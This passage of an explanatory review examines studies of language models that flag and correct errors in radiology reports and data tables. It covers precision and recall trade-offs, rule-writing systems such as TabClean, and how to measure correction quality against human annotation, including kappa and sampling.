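A much larger study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), had far better results. It collected 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists read all of them without seeing any model's output and found errors in 4.6%. Qwen3, the best of five models in a preliminary comparison, flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct.

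The study reports that Qwen3 left a share of 0.99 of clean reports unchanged. If that figure is exact, the false-alarm rate is 1% and precision is 83%. A precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which also rounds to 0.99. When few reports contain errors, two decimal places are too coarse to determine precision. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the same detection rate, precision would be about 65% in an archive where 1% of reports contain errors.

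Higher prevalence therefore explains only a small part of Qwen3's advantage over the multipass framework, whose false-alarm rate was about 7.5%. The difference in what counted as an error probably explains more. In Kunming, typing errors, wrong numbering and misused words all counted, and Qwen3 was almost perfect at finding them. Kim, Lee and colleagues would have counted a flag on a typing error as false. Qwen3's precision was lower on errors closer to those the multipass framework was meant to find, at 83% for findings missing from one part of a report and 75% for contradictions between the findings and the conclusion.

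Qwen3's accuracy in the Kunming study calls for some caution because it differed between two sets of reports. It was 0.99 on the full set but 0.96 in the preliminary comparison, which used 10,000 of the same reports. The lower figure is hardly better than the 0.95 of a program that never flags anything. The preliminary sample had a larger share of MRI reports, but Qwen3 was wrong on only 1.2% of MRI reports in the full set, so the mix can't explain the gap. The two results may come from different scoring methods.

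Qwen3 also agreed with the final labels more closely than the two radiologists had agreed with each other. Its F1 against those labels was 94%, while the radiologists' agreement on which reports were faulty, on a measure equivalent to F1, was 79% before they discussed their differences. Such a gap is possible because discussion removes careless slips, but it is remarkable for a general-purpose model.

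Qwen3 also did fairly well on 44,839 reports from a second hospital. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty reports and on clean ones, was 0.94 there, compared with 0.98 at the first hospital. The same two radiologists labelled both sets, so this tests whether the model works on another hospital's reports, but not whether other experts would agree with the labels. The study scored Qwen3's flags and explanations but not its corrections, so it can't show whether applying those corrections automatically would have improved the reports.

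### What raises precision, and what it costs in recall

A verifying pass helps as long as it blocks more false changes than correct repairs. In the radiology test, the version with a separate verifying pass raised about half as many false flags as the two-pass version (74 instead of 151) and still caught every known error that the two-pass version caught. If a verifier did the same in the archive, the model would alter 495 clean entries instead of 990, and 685 errors would remain instead of 1,180. If it also blocked 5% of the correct repairs, about 725 errors would remain, still clearly fewer than without the verifier.

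Requiring two models to agree is a stricter version of the same idea. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a study in which two models agreed in flagging only 606 of 55,339 real reports, or 1.1%. Radiologists can check that many flags by hand. But they won't see an error that either model misses, so recall can't be higher than the weaker model's.

Looking for fewer types of error can also raise precision, but not always. A narrower search lowers both the prevalence of errors and the false-alarm rate, and precision improves only if the false-alarm rate falls by a larger proportion. When GPT-4o searched the Taiwanese reports only for confusions of left and right, nearly four in five of its flags were still false. Narrowing works better when it removes the types of error that cause most false alarms, which in Kunming were omissions and contradictions.

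Limiting a tool to one type of error can greatly reduce recall. In Zhou and colleagues' main test set, 202 of the 1,431 errors were wrong locations. DeepSeek-R1 found 96% of these, but if it had looked only for wrong locations, it would have found only about 14% of all the errors. It would have missed all 552 omissions, the largest group.

Rules improved precision more in Taiwan. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the body parts and sides mentioned in each report. An ordinary program then decided whether these fit the examination, using a radiologist's lists of what each examination can show. For example, a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, so a fractured right collarbone is acceptable in a chest report but not under the heading of a left shoulder X-ray.

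| Left-right errors | Precision, real reports | Recall, real reports | Recall, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 22% | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-4o with rules | 70% | 89% | 93% |

The rules tripled precision on the real reports without lowering recall, and they lowered recall by less than three points on the balanced set. But a specialist had to spend time writing them, and they work for only one kind of error. Recall on the real reports is also uncertain, because the published figures are consistent with a test containing only about 18 errors.

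Conventional software can instead do the first screening, and a model can then check what it flags. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial tool for flagging left-right errors whose flags were wrong for 64% of 898 reports. A generative model that rechecked flagged reports was 97.4% accurate, or 98.3% when it was also given the images. Such a recheck can remove nearly all the false alarms, but it can't catch errors that the first tool missed.

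### Are false alarms cheap if a person only looks at the flags?

A supporter of these tools could reply that none of this matters much if the model only flags entries. A false alarm would then waste a minute of someone's time, which is far less serious than the harm a missed error could do to a patient. The reply is convincing for the invented archive, where a reviewer would have to check only the 1,890 flagged entries, less than 2% of the total. Even if the reviewer accepted one in ten of the false changes and every change to a faulty entry, the number of errors would fall from 1,000 to 289.

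The reply fails when there are too many false flags. If the model flagged 17% of the clean entries, about GPT-4's rate on the head CT reports, the reviewer would face nearly 17,000 false flags. Accepting one in ten would add about 1,700 errors, twice as many as the model repaired. Correction reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer accepts fewer false changes than correct repairs. In the radiology test, that means accepting fewer than 12 of the 179 false flags (about 7%) with a single prompt, and fewer than 19% with all three passes. Both limits become harder to meet as reviewers tire.

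Reviewers' time also costs much more than the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues value a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flag takes a minute to review, the three-pass framework costs about $420 per 1,000 reports, of which less than $6 is for the model. Each real error found then costs about $30, compared with about $76 for the single prompt. That is worth paying to catch a report that names the wrong side of the body before an operation, but not to catch a misspelling. The remaining false flags may also take longer than a minute each, because the framework has already removed those easiest to dismiss.

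False alarms cause the least trouble when the person who wrote the record sees the flag at once and can tell from the text whether it is right. In Wuhan, Pan and colleagues installed a program that uses a small language model and a set of rules to check each radiology report within seconds of submission. A pop-up alerts the doctor to any suspected error. The share of reports with an error fell from 4.19% in the year before installation to 0.85% in the 16 months after, and 44 of the 46 radiologists said they were satisfied.

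The comparison has no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the drop. With 1.4 million reports, the program probably counted most of the errors, in which case neither figure includes the errors it can't detect. But a drop this large suggests that doctors did act on the alerts. The same result would be harder to get from an old archive, where a report's author may have left and a reviewer might need the original scan to judge a single flag.

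## Is it safer for a model to write cleaning rules than to edit tables directly?

A radiologist in Taiwan had to help write the rules that cut GPT-4o's false alarms. When the records are tables, a language model can write such rules itself. People can read and test the rules before an ordinary program applies them to every row. If the errors follow a pattern, such as times in several formats, this is safer than letting a model edit entries one at a time. But a bad rule damages every row it matches, and many errors follow no pattern that a rule could describe.

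### Cleaning tables without a language model

The traditional way to clean a table is to write down constraints on its entries. Often the constraint is that one column determines another, as a hospital's ID number determines its city. *GIDCL*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of four rows for the same hospital, where three list the city as Dothan and one lists it as Monticello. They can't all be right, and the majority suggests that Monticello is the error. HoloClean, a research tool, combines such constraints with statistics to choose between possible values.

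Someone who knows the data has to write these constraints. Two other tools, Raha and Baran, learn from examples instead. A person corrects a few rows, often 20, and Raha learns which features of an entry indicate an error. Baran then proposes many replacements for each suspect entry, and a classifier trained on the person's corrections picks the most plausible one.

Tools like HoloClean have trouble when the right value is not already in the table. Wang and colleagues, who developed TabClean, found the right value among HoloClean's candidates for 98.8% of the errors in a table of hospitals, but for only 1.6% in a table of tax records and none in a table of flight times. A language model can supply values it has learned elsewhere. For example, it may have learned that the Austrian postcode 4020 belongs to Linz, so "Lienz", another Austrian town, is probably a typing error beside that postcode.

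### Contact details in Austria

In *Detecting and Cleaning Errors in Personal Contact Information with Large Language Models* (2025), Glock, Dominka-Kiss and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. With experts from Austrian Post, they combined real Austrian addresses with invented people and planted errors in batches of 5,000 records. Some errors were stray characters, and others were valid values that didn't fit the rest of the record, such as a Vienna postcode for an address in Salzburg. Four models read the records one at a time, reported which entries were wrong and proposed corrections. The table gives F1 scores for the two models the researchers judged best, and for Raha and Baran.

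| Column | Detection: Raha | Detection: Llama 3.3 | Detection: GPT-4.1 | Correction: Baran | Correction: Llama 3.3 | Correction: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Country | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| City | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Postcode | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Date of birth | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
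| Phone number | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 14 columns | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The models did much better than the older tools, but they raised a lot of false alarms. For first names, they found 80% of the errors on average, but only half of their flags were right. They marked 77712 as too short for a phone number, although some old Austrian numbers are that short. When a dialling code contained a stray character, they often flagged the country code and the phone number too.

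Some of the false alarms were reasonable. The supposedly clean data included odd combinations, such as an Austrian address with a French government email. A careful clerk would also question that, but it counted as a mistake in the scoring.

The models also broke local conventions. They often changed a damaged country entry to "AT" or "Austria" when the data used "AUT". Baran had learned "AUT" from the data, and a one-line rule could have enforced it.

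The gap between the models and the older tools is probably exaggerated. Yan and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for Raha on five standard tables, so its near-zero scores here are surprising. Contact details rarely repeat from row to row, which may leave Raha with few patterns to learn, but it may also have been set up incorrectly. On a second dataset, supplied by Austrian Post, Baran's correction scores are identical to Raha's detection scores in all seven columns. To match them, Baran would have had to repair every error Raha found, including missing house numbers, so a copying mistake seems more likely.

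On the same company data, Llama 3.3 scored 0.83 for correcting streets but 0.00 for house numbers, emails and dates of birth. The missing house numbers, for instance, could not be worked out from the rest of the record. Glock and colleagues conclude that fully automatic cleaning is not yet feasible, but that models are extremely valuable as part of the process, especially if a person verifies the results.

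### Errors that no single row reveals

Reading a table directly also gets harder as the table grows. In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) gave ten models whole tables of invented customers and asked them to list the errors. When 1% of the entries were wrong, GPT-5.1 found 90% of the errors among 1,000 entries but only 30% among 20,000. Claude Opus 4.5 found them all at both sizes, but when 10% of the entries were wrong, its score fell from 80% to 62% as the table grew. These scores measure recall, which the study calls accuracy, so they don't count false alarms.

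A program can process any number of rows, but a model must detect an error before it can write a program to fix it. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) gave four models a Python interpreter and three tables of classifier training data that contained planted errors. Each time a model submitted a cleaned table, it received the classifier's updated score on clean test data.

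The models could repair errors visible within a single row. They made the most progress on a list of Titanic passengers, where the planted errors included women recorded as male despite having "Mrs" or "Miss" in their names. They mostly missed errors visible only across several rows. In a table of 100,000 hotel bookings, Bendinelli and colleagues added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. Each figure was plausible on its own, but the figures for that year were out of line with those for other years. No model found the shift. The models tended to print summary statistics, look for negative or missing values, and then submit a new version.

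Two data scientists, who had an hour for each table, did not improve the hotel data either, so this weakness is not unique to language models. The models tested are old, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did somewhat better when given ten times as much text. The test is also an imperfect guide to record correction, because a classifier can improve even if many entries are still wrong.

### Knowing where the errors are is not enough

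In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested newer models on tables with missing, badly formatted or contradictory values. The models had to find every row with an error that could change the answer to a question such as "What is the average age gap between film couples?"

The order of the rows affected what the models found, even though it didn't change the right answer. When GPT-5 Mini read the tables directly, it found all the relevant faulty rows in 44% of cases if they were near the top and in 61% if they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 showed the same pattern. All three also did worse when the faulty rows were further apart. Position mattered less when the models could inspect the table with code. A fixed rule that checks each row separately would give the same result in any order.

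Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on 154 cases in which people had identified the errors and decided how to handle them. The models answered each question from the original table, from a copy with the errors marked, and from a copy with the errors repaired. When the models could run code, they were 39 to 59 percentage points more accurate with the repaired tables than with the marked ones. Marking the errors made little difference.

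The markers may have made the task harder, because they turned numbers into text that a program can't add up. The repaired tables also left out rows that people had judged beyond repair, which spared the models a difficult decision. Even so, the gap is so large that choosing the right repair must be a big part of the problem, and being able to write code doesn't solve that part.

### Cleaning scripts for clinical data

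*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Data Cleaning and Feature Engineering* (Babli, Gairola et al., 2026) tested cleaning scripts that three models from 2024 wrote for clinical data. Each model received 50 random rows and a description of the columns. Its scripts had to fill in missing values, deal with implausible ones, correct data types, remove duplicates and convert units. The three datasets cover about 93,000 intensive-care stays, hospital admissions and survey participants, and two experts checked 2,000 records from each.

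On records from a Boston hospital, scripts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a conventional script. On NHANES, a US government health survey, the scores were 0.87 and 0.74. Cleaning the hospital data also made it easier to predict which patients would die. A standard prediction program ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 85% of the time after Claude's cleaning, 80% after conventional cleaning and 76% with no cleaning.

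The conventional script was a weak baseline because it filled every gap in a column with the same typical value. Babli and colleagues also report only F1 for the cleaning tasks, so we can't tell how many correct entries the models' scripts changed.

The score of 0.91 for filling in missing values presumably measures whether the experts found the values reasonable, since they had no way of knowing what an unrecorded blood test would have shown. A reasonable estimate can be useful in a statistical study of thousands of patients, but in one patient's record it would be an invented correction.

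### How TabClean writes and tests its rules

TabClean tests each script against human corrections before using it on the whole table. It works in eight steps:

1. People correct a sample of rows, which takes one to two hours.
2. A program profiles the sample. It counts missing and common values, lists the formats in each column and looks for columns that nearly determine others.
3. A model diagnoses the errors and sorts the possible repairs by evidence. It can plan a repair if the format makes the right value clear or if other entries support it. It has to skip repairs that need outside knowledge.
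4. A model plans the repairs as guarded clauses. Each clause changes one column and has a guard, which is a condition that an entry must meet before the program may change it.
5. A model turns the plan into a Python program, which must leave unsupported or ambiguous values alone.
6. The program runs on the sample, and the system compares the result with the human corrections. A model reviews the mistakes and suggests changes to the plan.
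7. After several rounds, the system picks the program with the best F1 on the sample, which may not be the latest one.
8. That program cleans the whole table without any language model.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with flight times, which should be written as 07:30 but also appear as 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM. A guarded clause for this column checks that an entry is in one of the known faulty formats and not already in the correct one.

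| Entry | Known faulty format? | Already in the right format? | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | yes | no | 07:30 |
| 7:30 | yes | no | 07:30 |
| 07:30 AM | yes | no | 07:30 |
| 07:30 | no | yes | 07:30 |
| Not available | no | no | Not available |
| 07:50 (the true time is 07:30) | no | yes | 07:50 |

The guard leaves the correct 07:30 alone, so running the program again would change nothing further. It also leaves "Not available", an entry that occurs in a standard table of flights. A model editing the table directly might replace it with a time. But the guard doesn't catch the wrong time of 07:50, because its format is right.

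### How well did the rules work?

Wang and colleagues compared TabClean with four other systems on six tables. One of them, HoloClean, had an F1 of 0.95 on the hospital table but no higher than 0.07 on any other. Cocoon, like TabClean, has a language model write cleaning code, but it makes a narrower range of repairs. IterClean has a model find, check and repair the values itself. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

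| Table | TabClean | Baran | IterClean | Cocoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1.00, 0.77, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.54, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.42, 0.59 |
| Flights | 1.00, 0.68, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.19, 0.32 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Beers | 1.00, 0.89, 0.94 | 1.00, 0.78, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.03, 0.07 |
| Tax | 1.00, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.73, 0.84 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
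| Rayyan (articles) | 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Movies | 0.99, 0.83, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

TabClean had the best F1 on every table except the hospital one. Its program for the 200,000-row tax table cost eight cents to write, while one pass over the table with IterClean cost $93.49. Using the latest program instead of the best one lowered the average F1 from 0.91 to 0.85.

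The precision scores are less impressive than they look, because wrong repairs of faulty entries don't lower them. The comparison was also uneven, since TabClean learned from between 110 and 369 corrected rows per table, while Baran had 20, IterClean had five and Cocoon had none. When TabClean had only ten random rows from the hospital table, its F1 there was 0.13. But Wang and colleagues found that precision stayed high with small samples, so having few examples mainly made TabClean miss errors rather than change correct entries.

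Some names in the hospital table have a letter replaced by an x, and no general rule can recover the right letter for a particular name. IterClean repaired more of these errors than TabClean did. Some of that advantage may come from the model's memory of real hospitals, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse in Yang and colleagues' test when the hospitals were invented. A model that edits a private register directly might therefore do less well than IterClean did on this table.

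The score of 0.99 on the tax table is weak evidence about real tax records because, as Yan and colleagues note, the table is synthetic. It comes from the makers of BART, a program that inserts errors into clean tables by rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* that such errors often look unlike real ones. For example, BART might turn a film's length from "142 min" into "142 mix". Errors like these are often easier to fix with a simple rule because a simple rule produced them.

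### Combining rules with trained models

GIDCL uses both approaches and needs only 20 corrected rows. GPT-4 Turbo writes rules for finding and correcting errors, and smaller models trained on the table handle errors the rules can't express. When Yan and colleagues removed the trained detection model, the score on the beer table stayed at 0.97. On the Rayyan table, which has a lot of free text, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.13. The written rules were enough for regular errors but missed most irregular ones.

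Yan and colleagues also tested GIDCL on two tables from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, which are closer to the records a public office keeps. On the table of facilities, GIDCL and HoloClean had almost the same F1 (0.76 and 0.75). But GIDCL's precision was 0.77, meaning 23% of its changes were wrong, while HoloClean's was 1.00. HoloClean repaired fewer of the errors (recall of 0.61 against 0.75), but an office that overwrites its records automatically might reasonably prefer it. On the table of hospital inpatients, HoloClean again had higher precision (0.96 against 0.90), but its recall was only 0.22, against GIDCL's 0.69.

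LasRepair++, the system in *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair*, uses language models to repair tables directly. A large model identifies which columns help to repair which others, and a small model trained on the table generates the new values. The small model is then retrained on the repaired table, with less weight given to low-confidence repairs. The system's average F1 was 18.1% higher than that of the best competing system. But it was given the location of every error in advance, so the test didn't measure how many clean entries it would change in practice. It also produces no repair rules for a person to read, so a reviewer would have to check the new values themselves.

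### What happens when a rule is wrong?

One of TabClean's rules for the tax table removes zeros from the start of ZIP codes, turning 00627 into 627. Wang and colleagues scored this as correct every time because the reference answers leave out the zeros too. But US ZIP codes have five digits, and some start with 0, including those in Massachusetts. Running the same program on a real register would damage every Massachusetts address in it.

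This rule is at least easy to read. Anyone who knows US addresses could reject it before it ran, and if it had already run, a program could put the zeros back. When a model edits entries one at a time, it may make a different mistake in each, and a reviewer who finds one learns little about where the others are. A program that changes only certain columns also can't cause the kind of damage that Laban and colleagues found when models repeatedly rewrote whole documents.

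Some rules are much harder to undo. In the food consumption table that Bendinelli and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged some landlocked countries that seemed to eat too much fish and wrote a rule that multiplied every figure above 15 by 0.3 in six of them. Nothing in the data supports the number 0.3. Only two of the six, Afghanistan and Nepal, were among the 11 countries whose fish figures the researchers had changed, so in the other four the rule could only have altered original figures.

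This rule would turn 20 into 6, and nobody could tell that 6 from a real one without the old table. Running it twice would turn 60 into 18 and then into 5.4. A guard that skips correct values prevents such repeated changes, but the format of an amount of fish doesn't show whether the amount is correct.

Rules can also change correct values that are exceptions to a pattern. In Yan and colleagues' sample table, one row is for a hospital in Monticello, Arkansas, and two are for a hospital in a Monticello in another state. A rule that gave each city its most common state would wrongly change the state in the Arkansas hospital's row.

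Testing on a sample can miss exceptions like this. If a rule damages one row in 100, people who check 150 rows at random have a 22% chance of seeing no damaged rows (0.99 to the power of 150). If it damages one row in 1,000, the chance is 86%, yet the rule would spoil about 200 rows in a table of 200,000. It therefore helps if someone who knows the data also reads the rule.

### Cases that need judgement

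Suppose a clinic keeps a table of daily levothyroxine doses. A rule that divides any dose above 400 micrograms by ten would correct the invented patient's dose from 500 to 50. But another patient might take 700 micrograms once a week because she forgets daily tablets, and a clerk might have entered that figure in the daily column. Her average daily dose is 100 micrograms, but the rule would record 70. A model that read her notes might avoid this error by finding the word "weekly". A safer rule would flag both doses without changing them.

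In many of the Austrian contact records, a rule can easily detect that the postcode and city don't match, but not which of them is wrong. The street may show which one it is, unless both cities have a street of that name. The models often flagged both entries, which is a false alarm for one of them but would at least send the record to a person. TabClean's instructions are to skip a repair when the table doesn't contain enough evidence for it.

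Models can also detect errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. One record in the company data gave the street as "Bregenz", the city as "6900" and the postcode as "Schloßgasse". A model detected that the three values were in the wrong columns and proposed the right arrangement. Glock and colleagues plan to use the model's explanations of such errors to write new validation rules. A person could then approve each rule once, and a program could check every other record for the same mix-up.

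## How should corrections be checked against human annotation?

Before an office lets a model or a cleaning rule overwrite its records, it needs to know how often the new values are right. The usual way to find out is to have people work out the right answers for a sample of records and compare the model's output with theirs. The work goes in this order:

1. Experts write guidelines that define an error and settle how to treat doubtful cases.
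2. At least two annotators label the same records independently, without seeing each other's answers or the model's output.
3. The researchers measure how well the annotators agree. If agreement is poor, they clarify the guidelines and try again on new records.
4. A third person, usually more expert, decides the cases on which the annotators differ. This is called adjudication, and the resulting answers are the reference standard.
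5. The researchers score the model against that standard, on records that nobody used to train it or to write its prompt.

Annotators must write down the right value for each faulty entry so that a model's corrections can be checked as well as its flags. If the right value can't be known, they must mark it as unknowable so that the score doesn't penalise a model for abstaining.

Annotation guidelines usually need several drafts. Al-Garadi, LeNoue-Newton and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Mortality Information From Publicly Available Sources*, had three nurses label names, dates and causes of death in obituaries, fundraising appeals and social media posts. The nurses practised on batches of 45 documents, discussing their differences and clarifying the guidelines after each batch. They could start the main annotation only once their agreement reached a set level. Such guidelines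 must specify, for example, whether "a sudden illness" counts as a cause of death (in this study it did not).

For the final test, a nurse and an early Llama model each named the cause of death in 600 new documents. A second nurse then judged both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. Depending on the source of the documents, the model was right about the main cause in 96% to 98% of cases and the nurse in 98% to 99.5%. Scoring a person by the same rule provides a baseline for the model's score.

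The last step, testing on fresh records, matters whenever someone has adjusted the prompt, because retesting on the old records mainly shows that the new prompt avoids mistakes they already knew about. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether hospital patients had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the past year. They studied its mistakes on notes from the University of Maryland's hospitals and rewrote the prompt, for example to exclude independent housing for older people. They then tested the new prompt on notes from another hospital, Johns Hopkins.

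### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of entries on which two annotators agree can be misleading when most entries are clean. If each of them marked 1% of entries as faulty at random, they would still agree on 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of entries on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

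Suppose two nurses each check the same 100 doses.

| | Nurse B: faulty | Nurse B: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: faulty | 15 | 5 |
| Nurse A: clean | 5 | 75 |

The two nurses agree on 90 of 100 doses, so pₒ is 0.90. Each nurse marks 20% as faulty. By chance, both would mark a dose as faulty 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and as clean 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

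Now suppose the nurses agree on only one faulty dose and 89 clean ones, and still differ on ten. They agree on 90 doses as before, but kappa drops to 0.11 because they rarely agree on which doses are faulty.

Kappa also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. In *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to pick out social media posts in which people described their own cancer. To check it, two raters read 200 posts the model had accepted and 200 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They agreed on 89.2%, for a kappa of 0.784. But the model had accepted only about 8% of all posts, and in a sample with that mix, the same percentage agreement would give a kappa of about 0.24. The raters would probably agree more often on such a sample, since many of the rejected posts must be easy to judge.

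Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, as Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. A free-text note has no such list, unlike a table, so one annotator might mark "500" as the error while another marks "levothyroxine 500 micrograms daily". Researchers can instead have annotators judge each sentence, as in MEDEC, or use a measure called gamma, which pairs up the marked passages and compares their positions and labels.

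But gamma is undefined when either annotator has marked nothing, so it leaves out every note that at least one of them considered clean. Kasner and colleagues score such cases separately, giving a text 1 if neither annotator marked anything, 1/2 if one of them marked a single passage, 1/3 if one marked two, and so on.

### Which entries to check, and how many

It is better to draw one sample from the entries that the model changed and another from the rest, as Yu and colleagues did, and then weight the results by the size of each group. The model can have done damage only in the entries it changed, and checking those measures its precision, but any errors it missed are among the entries it left alone. A purely random sample would contain too few changes to measure precision well. In the invented archive of 100,000 entries, the model changed 1,890, so a random sample of 500 would include only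 nine or ten of them.

Samples also have to be larger than most people expect. Suppose a model makes no false changes in a test on 300 clean entries. If its true false-change rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the test can rule out only rates above about 1%. With n clean entries and no false changes, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

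| Clean entries tested, with no false change | Highest rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the archive, overwriting reduces the number of errors only if the false-change rate is below 0.82%. Showing that it is would take about 365 clean entries if the model made no false changes, or about 580 if it made one, so a perfect result on 300 would not be enough.

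The same rule applies to missed errors. The model left 98,110 of the archive's entries alone, and 100 of these contain errors. People who checked 300 of them would have a 74% chance of finding no errors. They could then conclude only that the model had missed at most about 980. Since the model found 900 errors, they could place its recall only between 48% and 100%, although it is actually 90%.

These figures assume that the results for different entries are independent. A sample of 300 entries provides much less evidence if the entries come from only ten patients or all match the same cleaning rule.

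### How often are the human annotators wrong?

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* (Rahman, Pechmann and Harris, 2026) used messages from online groups of people giving up smoking. For each message, two trained assistants chose one of 25 labels, such as a craving or a nicotine patch that wouldn't stick, and an expert settled their differences. The kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.93.

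Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on these labels, after removing most of the off-topic chat because it made up more than half the messages. On the test messages, the model disagreed with the human label 15% of the time, and an expert reviewed each disagreement. Only the human label was wrong in 39% of these cases, only the model was wrong in 55%, and both were wrong in 6%. At least 7% of the human labels in this test set were therefore wrong.

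Many of the mistakes involved messages that fitted two labels. If someone had quit smoking but was struggling with cravings, the guidelines put the craving label first, because the person needed help with cravings. Assistants sometimes chose "smoke-free" instead.

Readers did worse in the nursing-home study. Each of the 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins had one reader. With the revised prompt, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 41 patients the readers had not and did not flag three they had. Goodman and colleagues rechecked these notes and found that the readers were wrong about 35 of the 41 and two of the three. Including the 45 patients both had flagged, at least 81 had lived in a facility, and the readers had overlooked 35 of them, or 43%. The study's reported kappa of 0.85 came from two other people, who read 50 of the Maryland notes.

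More review helps, but it takes a lot of work. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and GPT-4o copied brain-scanner settings from 44 scientific papers. Each answer counted as one position, including a blank for a setting that a paper did not report.

| | Accuracy | Positions |
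|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 792 |
| GPT-4o, with defensible answers counted as right | 97.7% | 792 |
| Graduate students | 94.2% | 396 |
| Full human review | 99.6% | 528 |

The percentages are not quite comparable, because GPT-4o filled in more positions. It had to split some measurements into up to three numbers, and the students did only nine of the 12 settings. The raw counts are closer. GPT-4o differed from the reference standard 35 times, or 18 if defensible answers count as right. Before review, the students and the senior researcher who added the other three settings made 30 mistakes in total.

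The full review took up to five passes and at least 60 hours. The model took about three hours to set up, then ran in 15 minutes for 90 cents. Even the full review left two errors, which the researchers found only by checking where it disagreed with the model. They would have missed any mistake that both made, so 99.6% is an upper limit.

Annotators and models should see the same version of a record, or a scorer may blame the model for an error in the file. One paper gave an angle of 7°, but its typesetter had used a small raised zero as the degree sign, and a program that converted the paper to plain text turned the angle into 70. The model read the converted text while the students worked from the original layout, so the conversion error looked like the model's mistake.

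The highest error rates come from FOLIO and MALLS, two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries.

These error rates are not purely human, because GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, although the dataset's creators described this part as human-checked. Some FOLIO entries are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole story count as faulty. In addition, 18% of sentences in FOLIO and 51% in MALLS had more than one defensible formula, so a scorer that accepts only one answer could reject a defensible one.

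Faulty labels can hide which model is better. Three models had almost equal accuracy, between 47.5% and 50.9%, when scored against FOLIO's original formulas. When scored against the corrected formulas, Gemma 4 reached 74%, GPT-4o-mini 62% and Qwen3 59%.

### Why re-checking only disagreements favours the model

The nursing-home, smoking and brain-scan studies all found human errors by reviewing cases where a model disagreed with the human label. This saves time, but rescoring the model after such a review is biased, because its score can rise but never fall. Reviewers may find that the model was right in some cases first counted as its mistakes, but they don't check the cases where it agreed with a wrong label, so those still count as correct.

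The nursing-home study shows how much correcting only the disputed labels can change a model's scores. Against the original labels, the model's precision was 52% and its recall 94%. With the disputed labels corrected, these would rise to 93% and 99%. But nobody reread the notes of the 978 patients who the readers and the model agreed had not lived in a facility. If both had missed ten patients who had, recall would be 88%. Because such shared errors were possible, Goodman and colleagues left their scores unadjusted.

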